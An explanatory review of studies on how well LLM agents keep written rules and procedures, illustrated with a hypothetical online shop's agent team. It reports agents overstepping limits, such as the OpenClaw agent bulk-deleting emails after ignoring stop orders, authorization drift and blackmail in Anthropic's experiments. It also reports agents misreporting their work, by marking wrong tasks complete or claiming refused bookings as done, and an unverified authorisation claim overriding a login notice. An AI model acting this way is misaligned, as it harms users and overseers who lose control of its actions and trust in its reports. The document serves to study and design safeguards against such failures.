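The paper's main figure for a single constraint, a fall of over 11%, seems to describe the best model, not the average. The 63% figure also needs careful reading, because it compares a first turn with one constraint to a last turn with three. Still, after the third constraint was added, the models did worse than in conversations that began with all three. A developer who adds rules one message at a time may therefore get less compliance than one who states them together.

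In another set of conversations, the user replaced the constraint every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41, so a long conversation evidently doesn't prevent a model from following a new rule. But accuracy then fell faster than it had at the beginning, perhaps because the old constraints were still in the text.

These rules covered style and format in chats, and most of the models were small or medium-sized open ones. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the software cut off the oldest text, which may sometimes have included the rule itself. The results are better evidence that compliance declines than of how fast it would decline in a current coding agent.

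Old information can also interfere with new. Kutomanov's review describes an experiment in which Wang and Sun had models read a stream of updates to several values and then report the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as outdated values accumulated, and Llama 4 Maverick went from nearly 100% with two values to below 5% with 46. The shop's rule 9, under which any later change cancels an approval, requires the same kind of tracking. After a day of edits and approvals, the planner has to know which approval is the latest and whether anybody has changed `src/` since. It can look up the current version each time instead of relying on its context window.

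### What a summary leaves out

Compaction can remove a rule if the summary leaves it out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the new context window contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

Where a rule is written therefore matters a great deal. If the shop's twelve rules are in the system prompt, they survive word for word, unless the harness summarises the system prompt too. The developer's morning message and any limit that one agent passes to another in a handoff message don't have this protection.

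Salle and colleagues tested whether rules survive repeated summaries on tasks in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message contained three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. Although the summary prompt included an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Each summary builds on the last, so a rule that has been dropped is not restored.

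About a third of the rules survived ten summaries, whereas only about 2% would have (0.69¹⁰) if every summary dropped each remaining rule with the same probability of 31%. This is probably because the models differ so much. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary and lost all three 80% of the time, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 and never lost all three. Only runs with many compactions have a tenth summary, so the later averages may also include a larger share of the models that drop more rules.

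The summaries mostly preserve what the agent needs to carry on. In 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents, Salle and colleagues identified 269 constraints that users had set before a compaction. The next summary dropped only 6% of those that described a feature to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can recover many of the features from the files it has already written, but an instruction like "don't touch the billing code" may exist only in the conversation.

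Compacting the context earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 did no worse in runs with 16 or more compactions. A developer who looks only at results will therefore probably not notice if compaction drops a written rule.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much heavier losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They inserted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into long histories, and on average only 17% survived compaction, compared with 81% in the real sessions in Salle's study. One reason for the gap is that they mostly used smaller open models. Another is that they built many of the histories by joining separate conversations on similar topics. Each chat history combined about 128 conversations, and a model summarising them could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first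 had expired. But even in coding sessions where the constraint was part of the original task, no method kept more than 28.6%.

Emphasis helped somewhat. On histories of tool use, putting "This is an important constraint" before the instruction raised the share of summaries that kept it from 24% to 38% with one summary prompt, and from 9% to 22% with another. Summaries usually kept instructions near the end of the history more often than those near the beginning, and they dropped far fewer from short histories than from long ones.

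Storing the instructions outside the summary worked much better. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any lasting constraint into a separate list, and add that list after every compaction. This preserved more than 90% of the constraints and raised the share of test questions on which a model chose the compliant action from about 54% to 93–96%. Each question had two possible answers, so 54% is close to chance. The shop's developer could do this by hand by keeping standing instructions in one short file that the harness reinserts after each compaction.

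Such a list also guards against deliberate omission. *Governance Decay* describes an attack in which someone influences what an agent reads so that the summary leaves out a legitimate safety rule.

### The inbox deletion of February 2026

The best-known case of a lost instruction involves Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can act on a user's accounts. Willison (2026) reproduces her description of what happened. She asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she says the agent lost the instruction in the process.

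The OpenClaw agent began deleting Yue's emails in bulk. She wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", but it kept going. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she ended the deletion by killing all the processes on the machine.

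Yue attributes the incident to compaction. That fits the sequence of events, but neither account includes the summary that would confirm it. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after she told it to stop, because those orders were new messages that an earlier compaction could not have removed. The harness may not have shown them to the model in time, or the model may have read them and continued. The published screenshot doesn't show which.

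Wang and colleagues recreated the situation 100 times with the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it received a scripted message that told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. When the same message also restated the original instruction, the number fell to 13.

The summaries kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction (37%) and in 8% of those that kept it, though the second figure rests on just two sessions.

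The 13 deletions after a reminder show that forgetting was only part of the problem. In one session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary omitted the condition and changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. An agent that reads such a summary has a new goal that conflicts with a reminder.

### When the rule stands in the way

Explicit rules can fail even before compaction could remove them from an agent's context. In the program-rebuilding tasks, agents that broke the rules against cheating started before the first compaction. Most runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro contained such cheating, although that model's context grew slowly and it rarely reached a compaction. Salle and colleagues chose these tasks partly because agents cheat on them less often than on others. The timing of the violations matters more than their exact frequency, because the study tested only a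 few tasks and used a language model to judge violations.

The timing also raises the possibility that breaking a rule leads the agent to omit it from its summary, rather than the reverse. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent already doing something forbidden may be less likely to restate the rule against it. The shop's developer can check this in the recorded trace, which shows whether the first forbidden tool call came before or after the rule disappeared.

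Anthropic tested explicit prohibitions under stronger pressure in its 2025 experiments on agentic misalignment. Models managing a fictional company's email read, for example, that the company planned to replace them, and some responded with harmful acts such as blackmail. Instructions forbidding such acts made them less common but did not eliminate them. The scenarios were contrived to leave few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary work.

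In ordinary work the temptations are milder, usually extra information or an extra step that would improve the result. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 tasks around such temptations in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*. In one, a user asks for a follow-up email to a customer and supplies a contact record with enough information to write it. The agent can also search private customer history and a manager's mailbox, which would make the email richer but goes beyond what the user authorised. Nobody tells the agent to look there. A program checks the agent's tool calls against a list of forbidden ones, and a language model separately judges whether the agent finished the task.

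The table gives five of the 13 models. An agent "drifted" if it made at least one forbidden call.

| Model | Runs that completed the task | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 83% | 24% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

Drift was usually avoidable, since in 86% of the tasks at least one model finished at least one run without a forbidden call. The three models with the highest drift rates also drifted consistently. When one of them drifted on a task at all, it did so in about 85% of its attempts at that task.

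Most of the excess was data collection, which peaked in the first half of a run, when the user's request was still recent. In the second half, agents tended to expand the task itself or continue past its natural end. The early peak is hard to explain by fading instructions, but it fits an agent that gathers whatever might be useful.

The experiment is weaker evidence about written rules than it might appear from its numbers. A human reviewer checked 20 of the tasks and found no explicit prohibition in any of the instructions. The limits were mostly ones a sensible employee would infer. Agents might drift much less under a specification prompt that forbids searching other people's mailboxes. Cao and colleagues also selected tasks that tempt agents to drift. Their automatic check accepted a task only if agents drifted in at least two of eight trial runs, and half of those runs used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B,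 which later had the highest drift rate of all. They therefore call the benchmark a stress test and do not claim that agents drift this often in normal use.

Limiting drift without reducing task completion proved difficult. Cao and colleagues split the job into planning and execution stages, which reduced drift on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 61% of runs to 8%. But among the runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. On the small Llama 3.1 8B, the same split increased drift from 12% to 21%.

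### Whether more capable models do better

Better models seem to retain rules more reliably. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost less than half as much accuracy as the average model in *SEQUOR* when it had one constraint to follow. GPT-5.3-Codex, the oldest model in the study by Salle and colleagues, wrote the summaries that lost the most rules. They think newer models may write better summaries, though they can't separate the effect of a model's age from differences in training.

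The authorisation tests showed the opposite pattern. Across the 13 models, task success and drift rose together, with a correlation of 0.86. This is partly because a model that can barely use its tools has few chances to misuse them. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, had by far the lowest drift rate and failed most of its tasks. But drift also varied among models with similar task success. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the five Qwen models all completed 90–93% of runs, while their drift rates ranged from 43% to 61%. The largest Qwen model had the lowest rate of the six.

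A short formula shows why better recall helps only up to a point. Let *q* be the probability that a rule is still in the context window when it matters, *k* the probability that the agent breaks it when it is there, and *l* the probability that the agent does the forbidden thing when the rule is gone. The overall probability is

*qk* + (1 − *q*)*l*

In the recreated inbox sessions, *q* was 25%, *k* was 8% and *l* was 37%, which gives the observed 30%. If a model never lost the instruction but otherwise behaved the same, this rate would fall to 8%. Better memory could not lower it further, because *k* depends on how strongly the task pulls against the rule and on what the agent is able to do about it.

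If the shop's developer moves the team to a stronger model, the planner may well retain the morning's instruction all day, which the developer can check by looking for it in the summaries. But the planner may still act without permission, and a test on small, easy changes won't show whether it waits. To find out, the developer would have to try a job in which everything is finished, the reviewer has approved, and nobody answers the planner's request for permission.

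## Do agents carry out the required steps before moving on?

Rules 5 to 8 of the online shop's prompt require agents to plan before coding, run the code before handing it off, run all the tests before approving it, and get approval before merging. These rules exist only as text, so each one holds only if the agent does the earlier step itself or makes sure a teammate has done it.

An agent can get past such a gate in four ways, and the discount repair could go wrong in any of them:

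- Skipping a step: the coder edits the line and hands it over without running the program.
- Doing steps in the wrong order: the reviewer writes its approval and then runs the 41 tests.
- Taking a forbidden action: a test fails, the reviewer withholds approval, and the planner merges anyway.
- Declaring a condition met without checking it: the reviewer runs its own three tests and writes that all 41 passed.

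Doing the steps in the wrong order does no harm if the tests pass, but if a test fails, the planner may already have merged. A single event can also fall under two headings. For example, a planner that merges without opening `review.md` has skipped a check, and if the file contains no approval, it has also taken a forbidden action. A program can find skipped steps, steps done out of order and forbidden actions in the recorded trace. To find a false declaration, it also has to compare what the agent wrote with what the agent ran.

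### Turning manuals into checks

Before a program can search a trace for such failures, someone has to work out which tool calls the written procedure requires in each situation, which is slow for a long manual. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 do most of this work for six manuals: an invented company's purchasing and travel rules, a guide to aircraft cabin safety, a doctor's duties in a video game, and customer service rules for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The cabin safety guide has 16,644 words and is the only one longer than 50 pages. The others have between 566 and 3,715 words.

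For each task, software selects related passages from a manual, and GPT-5.4 writes a concrete request that those passages cover, such as an order for a monitor that is in stock. GPT-5.4 then writes checks on the trace. A check may require a call to `check_inventory`, forbid a call to `create_purchase_order`, or require one call to come before another.

The model can misread the manual, so it also writes a separate description of the same passages, listing what must be true before each tool call and what the call changes. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true at once, then compares the checks with this description. It looks for a sequence of at most 16 calls that passes every check but breaks a condition in the description. Suppose the checks for the shop required an approval and a merge but left out the tests. The solver would find the sequence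 "approve, merge", which passes the checks but skips the tests. For each check, the solver also looks for a sequence that the description allows and that fails only that check, a sign that the check may be too strict. GPT-5.4 repairs the checks or the description, whichever seems wrong, for up to five rounds.

The final collection contains 285 of the 703 generated tasks. Two texts by GPT-5.4 can agree and both be wrong, since the model could misread a passage the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected all the tasks that passed and found no such errors, though they removed a few tasks for other faults.

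Each of the six models attempted every task five times, and an attempt succeeded only if it passed all the task's checks. Qwen3.6 36B did best overall. The table shows the other five models' results on two of the customer service manuals.

| Model | Telecom: average attempt | Telecom: all five attempts | Retail: average attempt | Retail: all five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.8% | 45.2% | 35.4% | 24.6% |
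| Gemma 4 8B | 53.5% | 38.7% | 28.8% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.7% | 45.2% | 29.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.4% | 29.0% | 41.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.0% | 29.0% | 28.1% | 17.5% |

The margins of error are 8 to 18 percentage points, so the order of the models means little. (The retail percentages are also only possible with 57 tasks, which is the number the paper gives elsewhere for the airline, so it may have swapped two labels.) The columns for all five attempts are more informative. If GPT-5.4 mini had the same 56.8% chance on every telecom task, then by the compounding formula for rules it would succeed five times in a row on only 6% of them. It did so on 45%. A model evidently tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time, so rerunning a failed task would often produce another failure.

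### Acting before looking

The six models failed 10,895 checks in all.

| What went wrong | Failed checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never made a required call | 6,349 | 58% |
| The agent never made the call that an ordering check refers to | 2,006 | 18% |
| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made both calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent took none of several permitted routes | 105 | 1% |

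Missing calls account for 76% of the failures, and the calls that agents most often left out were mostly lookups. Agents failed to fetch the details of a shop's product 615 times, to check the stock 449 times and to fetch a customer's order 357 times. Many of the forbidden calls also result from skipped lookups. For example, an agent that orders a monitor without checking the stock may buy one that is already in the warehouse.

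In one task, a customer wants to swap an item in an order and charge the difference to a payment method. In all five attempts, Qwen3.6 36B made six lookups, found that the order could no longer be changed, and changed nothing. Gemma 4 8B and Qwen3 8B looked up the order and immediately tried to modify it, also in all five attempts.

The agents mostly acted before looking anything up, or before looking up enough. On the telecom tasks, the models changed something before looking anything up in 20–41% of attempts. Three of the five models compared never did this on the retail tasks, yet the missing product lookups were in retail. A reviewer in the shop that reads the changed line and approves it without running the tests would be acting much the same way.

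These shares measure only indirectly how often agents skip steps. Some agents used the right tool with the wrong inputs, which counts as a missing call. Frequent omissions also hide some ordering errors, because agents can only get two calls in the wrong order if they make both. The shares also depend on how many checks of each kind GPT-5.4 wrote. Still, they suggest that a developer gains little by explaining the order of the steps again. Naming the lookup that each gate needs may help more. For example, the shop's rule 8 could require the planner to open `review.md` and compare the version in it with the current one.

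The six models in this test were small or medium-sized, so current models may not have the same weakness. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50 tasks from a payments company, with 789 documents and 601 business tools. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 191 tool calls per run, compared with 112 in the reference solutions, and most of the extra calls were lookups. It succeeded in only 43% of runs. Its success rate rose to 50% when it was given the right documents, and to 70% when it was told at the start everything the customer knew. The agent searched the database thoroughly but often failed to get the necessary facts from the customer or to retain them.

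### Why the final result can hide a skipped step

Many tests of agents on written procedures look only at the answer. *SOP-Bench* uses procedures by human experts, such as registering patients, inspecting aircraft and classifying dangerous goods. In its first version, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) reported average success rates of 27% for agents that simply call tools and 48% for agents that also write out their reasoning between calls. The current version, by Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026), has 2,411 tasks in 12 domains. Its best model for both kinds of agent is Claude 4 Opus, with 68% and 72%. (The public release is different again: *One Step at a Time* (2026) counts 2,163 tasks in 14 domains.)

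The newest model tested was Claude Opus 4.5, so these scores are already dated. But newer models do not always do better. Among the agents that write out their reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 4 to 5 points lower than their predecessors in the Claude 4 family.

The number of steps in a procedure was a poor predictor of its difficulty. Agents averaged an 84% success rate on a fraud procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points, but 28% on a video annotation procedure with eight steps. The video procedure has more words than the fraud procedure and provides 26 tools, though an agent needs only six. When the researchers removed the other 20, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 21% to 37%.

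Claude 4 Opus marked practically every task complete, including the three in ten that it got wrong, so its completion reports are almost useless for judging whether the work was correct. A correct answer also doesn't show that an agent followed the procedure. The simpler version of the fraud procedure has three possible outcomes. If they were equally common, an agent that skipped every lookup and guessed would be right a third of the time. If the shop's coder never runs its one-line changes, the omission does no harm until a line is wrong, and until then the developer has no reason to suspect it from the results.

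Sometimes a later step also repairs the damage. Zhao and colleagues describe an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent pays a $60 bill, and a later refund brings the balance back to at least $20. The final balance is acceptable, but the account was empty until the refund arrived. Their evaluation therefore checks the goal separately from the rules that apply along the way. The last column of the table includes runs that failed to reach the goal.

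| Model | Reached the goal | Reached it and kept every rule | Broke a rule along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 4.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 64.7% | 61.3% | 5.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48.0% | 43.3% | 29.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 46.7% | 43.3% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42.0% | 32.7% | 28.0% |

For the two strongest models, checking only whether a run reached the goal would miss few or no violations, although Claude Opus 5 had just one run per task. Their main difficulty was reaching the goal. Qwen3.8-27B broke a rule in 14 of the 63 runs that reached the goal. In eight of these, the agent tried to carry out an operation before anyone had approved it, and the software rejected the attempt. The shop has no such software, so the same attempt there would have resulted in an unapproved merge.

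### Notices that deny access

An agent may also meet a gate that its prompt doesn't mention, in the system it enters. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents disconnect when a server displays a notice at login. The agents had working credentials and the harmless task of reporting how full the server's disk was. The notice prohibited automated access to the production system and told any AI agent to disconnect and report the notice to its operator, but nothing blocked agents that continued.

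GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always completed the task when the notice was absent, but they and Claude Code always withdrew when it was present. Munirathinam then added to the system prompt a claim that the server's owner had authorised the check.

| Agent | Withdrew: notice only | Withdrew: notice and authorisation claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Code | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

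In a larger experiment without the claim, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 attempts, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. GPT-4o's perfect score in the small experiment was therefore partly luck, and the claim may have changed its behaviour less than the table suggests.

GPT-4o was right to go ahead if the owner really had authorised the check. But the agent had only the text to go by, and Claude Code treated the notice on the server as more authoritative than the claim in its prompt. A planner in the shop could face a similar choice if the coder's handoff message said that the developer had already approved the merge. Whether the planner follows rule 8 may then depend on which model it runs on.

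The agents did distinguish prohibitions from milder notices. None withdrew when the notice only warned them or asked them to slow down. But no agent passed the warning on to its operator, and the request to slow down had no measurable effect.

Some agents that would turn back at login did not stop once they were working. Munirathinam had agents run a longer health check on the server and inserted an order to halt after the first or second command. When the order came at the end of a command's output, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini neither stopped nor mentioned it in 20 attempts. When it came as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it in all 20 attempts but still ran the remaining commands. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been the least likely of the four models to turn back at login, stopped in 16 of 20 attempts when the order was in the command output. These models are one to two years old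 and the samples are small, so the differences between models are more informative than any single rate.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in checking traces. Claude Code's traces contained a disk command because the login returned the notice and the command's output together. Claude Code withdrew and explained why, but a program that counted commands would have recorded a violation.

### Whether more formal wording helps

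If agents miss steps because the prompt is loosely worded, a developer could write the procedure more like a program. *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) specifies the procedure in the prompt as a finite state machine, which lists the states, the actions in each state, and the events that lead from one state to another. For the shop, the states might be planning, coding, review, approved and merged. An approval would lead from review to approved, and any edit to `src/` would lead back to review.

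In Jin's own, much simpler test, a model plays a maths tutor for a kindergarten child, who can choose easy or hard questions and then type "MORE" or "CHANGE" after each one. Jin wrote this procedure at four levels of formality. Level 1 is a short sketch, level 2 has numbered steps and fixed phrases, level 3 gives each state its own block with explicit jumps, and level 4 adds instructions to wait, words such as "MUST" and a list of critical rules. Each model ran each version 20 times on a script of 21 turns. The score is the share of turns completed before the first mistake, so a tutor that errs on turn 7 gets 6/21, or 0.29.

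| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

ChatGPT-5 did far worse with the strictest version because the prompt specified "MORE" and the model often rejected "more" in lowercase. The shop's program had the same fault with `spring10`. Arguably, ChatGPT-5 followed the text more faithfully than DeepSeek did. A formal procedure contains more details that a model can take literally, so the developer has to get all of them right.

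Jin may be right that each model has its own best level of formality, but the four versions also differ in content. Level 1 has no instruction to mark the child's answer, and only level 4 has instructions for handling an unclear reply such as "yes", although the script includes one. Some of the improvement between levels could come from the added information, regardless of its format.

Specific instructions may matter more than formal ones. Similarly, *One Step at a Time* hypothesizes that agents fail on business procedures more from a lack of specific instructions than from complexity. It adds that the way an agent receives the instructions affects how faithfully it follows them. Nandi and colleagues give an example from a Texas health centre, whose procedure requires staff to verify a patient's insurance before the appointment and again before check-in, but doesn't explain how to do it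 or why they must do it twice. Experienced staff know what counts as verified. An agent has to guess, and arranging the text into states wouldn't supply the missing information.

The shop's rule 5 has a similar gap, because "what result to expect" could mean almost anything. A better version would require at least one input with its expected output, such as a €50 order with the code `spring10` costing €45. The coder could then check whether the plan meets the condition, though it would still have to open `plan.md` to do so.

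## What changes when software enforces the required steps?

Only the text of rule 8 keeps the shop's planner from merging before the reviewer has approved. An enforced gate adds a check between the planner's tool call and its execution:

1. The model writes a tool call, such as `merge`.
2. The harness holds the call and reads the records that the rule depends on.
3. It compares the call and the records with the rule.
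4. If the rule allows the call, the harness runs it. If not, it returns a refusal with a reason in place of the tool's result.
5. The model reads the result or the refusal and continues.

For the shop's merge rule, the check could look like this:

```
when an agent calls merge:
    version  = fingerprint of the files in src/
    approval = latest approval in the harness's records

    if the caller is not the planner:
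        refuse "Only the planner merges."
    if there is no approval:
        refuse "No approval yet. Ask the reviewer to test this change."
    if approval.version differs from version:
        refuse "src/ has changed since the approval. Ask for a new review."
    if the harness has no passing run of all tests on version:
        refuse "The tests have not passed on this version."

    merge exactly this version
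```

A fingerprint is a short code computed from the files' contents, so any edit changes it. With this check, even a planner that has lost rules 8 and 9 in a compaction cannot merge unapproved code through the merge tool.

The check is only as reliable as the records it uses. In the original set-up, any agent can write to `review.md`, so a planner could respond to a refusal by writing the approval itself. The developer therefore has to replace that file with an `approve` tool that only the reviewer can call, and have the harness run all the tests when the tool is called. If the planner can run arbitrary commands, it can also bypass the gate by merging with an ordinary version-control command.

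### Violations without an error message

Gates matter most where a tool carries out any well-formed request. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied such tools in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer service conversations. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists and then cancels it, even when the written policy forbids this. In 78% of the failures of an agent running on GPT-4o mini, the database ended up in a wrong state and no tool reported an error.

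Reddy and his co-authors added four gates, each a short function that doesn't use a language model. The first allows a cancellation only if the fare, the timing, the insurance and the flights already taken permit it. The second checks baggage changes, the third forbids changes to the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before altering it. The share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the gain was almost the same when the experiment was repeated with three times as many runs. The share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate had blocked an action.

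In one task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation. Agents with gates handled this correctly in 16 of 16 runs, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. A more forceful prompt would not have helped, because the agent was wrong about the facts, not the rule. For the other failures, Reddy and colleagues did not test whether repeating the rules in the prompt would have worked as well. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, also tried to make forbidden changes. Gates raised its success rate from 61% to 72%, but that experiment was small and nobody has repeated it.

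In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the tools already reject forbidden changes, so a gate mostly repeats their checks. Success on eight of these tasks fell from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. The drop could be chance, but most of it is explained by a faulty gate that refused calls even after they had been corrected.

Even in the airline tasks, some gates worked much better than others. The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all of them correctly. The baggage gate blocked 42, but the reference solution also makes 40 of those calls. When the researchers removed the gates one at a time from a larger set of five, the success rate fell only when they removed the cancellation gate.

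When one of these gates crashes, it lets the call through, which avoids blocking correct work. A merge can usually wait, so the shop's developer would do better to have a crashed gate block the merge.

### Showing, telling and enforcing

An agent behind a gate may do better simply because the gate's messages contain information that other agents lack. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) separates the effect of this information from that of enforcement by delivering the state of a task at four strengths. In its test, a user gives an agent a purchasing plan whose steps depend on one another, then asks for the steps over 44 turns, often out of order. The user also cancels one step, mentions finished steps again and asks the agent to redo one of them. An episode succeeds only if the agent carries out every step that is due exactly once, redoes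 the requested step and does nothing else.

The table gives the share of successful episodes for plans with ten steps.

| What the agent receives | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each reply | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan and the conversation | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Also an accurate checklist every turn | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| An instruction every turn, such as "already done" | 84% | 88% | 68% |
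| The same instruction, with a gate behind it | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The last row is high partly because of how the test is set up. A program with no memory that tried to carry out every request would succeed 99% of the time behind the same gate. The row therefore measures how accurate the gate's records were, and is weak evidence about the models. For Qwen3-235B, the gate's lead over the instruction also depends on the scoring. If a booking code quoted inside a refusal doesn't count as a booking, the lead is too small to distinguish from chance.

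People writing prompts can learn more from the difference between the checklist and the instruction. Agents repeated finished steps even when the checklist marked them as done, but they mostly obeyed a sentence that applied the checklist to the current request. Even without a gate, the shop's harness could do the same by telling the planner "the approval is out of date, do not merge" as soon as that is true.

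Zhang and colleagues also had Qwen3-235B keep its own status list, which nobody verified. The agent succeeded in 70% of episodes, compared with 55% when it only had to read an accurate checklist. Having to record its progress may therefore help an agent keep track of its work, even if nobody else uses the record. With its own list, the agent still wrongly redid finished steps 21 to 27 times per 128 episodes.

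On the airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues used, a gate raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. The model reached 52% when it saw the same information without enforcement, so most of the gain in completed tasks needed no enforcement. Unlike showing the information, the gate blocked every change that broke one of its rules. It made no difference to the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which rarely attempted such changes.

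In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) compare guiding agents through a fixed order of steps with enforcing that order. They work for the company that sells SKILDER, a product that gives agents tools one role at a time, and they tested a simulation of it. In the test, a customer asks for a refund after an outage. Company policy requires the agent to check what the customer is entitled to, open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a 50% credit. The agent may give a refund only after the customer has declined both offers. Six models each made five attempts under each condition.

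| Condition | Refund paid too early | Task completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| SKILDER, order given as guidance | 5 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| SKILDER, order enforced | 0 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| All tools available, order given as guidance | 9 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| All tools available, order enforced | 0 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

Enforcement stopped every early payment but did not reliably produce more completed tasks. In the enforced SKILDER runs, the software blocked a refund in 12 attempts, and the agent went on to issue a valid refund in only eight of them. The differences in completion are too small to be conclusive with 30 attempts.

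Another of their tests shows that a gate's protection can be narrow. A customer demanded a $1,200 refund, but the agent's role allowed at most $500, and the agent was supposed to pass the case to a person. No refund above the limit went through in 60 attempts, though only one agent tried to make one. In nine attempts, however, the agent paid a partial refund that the customer had not asked for. The gate allowed these refunds because it checked only the amount, which was within the limit.

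### What the agent does after a refusal

A gate can block an agent's call, but it cannot make the agent produce a better one. In one airline task that Reddy and colleagues describe, the agent repeatedly ran into the same gate and failed all five runs.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, compared two ways of refusing. They write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example,

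G(search → F cite)

means that at every point (G), if the agent searches, then it must at some later point (F) cite something. Software can't refuse a call for breaking this rule, because until the run ends the agent may still cite. It can enforce a ban on citing before the first search, since the forbidden call itself breaks the rule. AgentLTL checks what it can before each call and everything else at the end.

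The "block-and-warn" setting refuses a call that breaks a rule but lets it through if the agent repeats it unchanged. The "soft-block" setting ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each model completed 360 runs per setting on artificial procedures with 2 to 50 required calls. The score is the weighted share of rules the agent followed.

| Model | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
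|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn raised the average from 0.76 to 0.85, although agents could override it by trying again, which they rarely did. Soft-block left the average at 0.75 because it ends the agent's run, so the agent can't carry out the remaining steps. Elkoussy and Perez write that soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but their own figures show this for three. They also warn that stopping partway through a transaction can itself do harm, such as leaving a change half made.

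Better compliance led to few additional correct answers, only about two percentage points on average with block-and-warn. Without enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had already answered correctly 94% of the time, while passing only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with the same score as the training signal raised its compliance on the full benchmark from 0.56 to 0.78 and its correct answers from 13% to 57%.

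The timing of a refusal also matters. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the agent learned only on the next turn that the gate had refused a booking, so 70 of 86 Qwen3.6-35B replies containing a refused booking read as if the agent had made it. When the notice came in the same turn, none of 89 did. The shop's planner would need to be told of a refused merge in the same turn, or it might tell the user that the discount works when the merge never happened.

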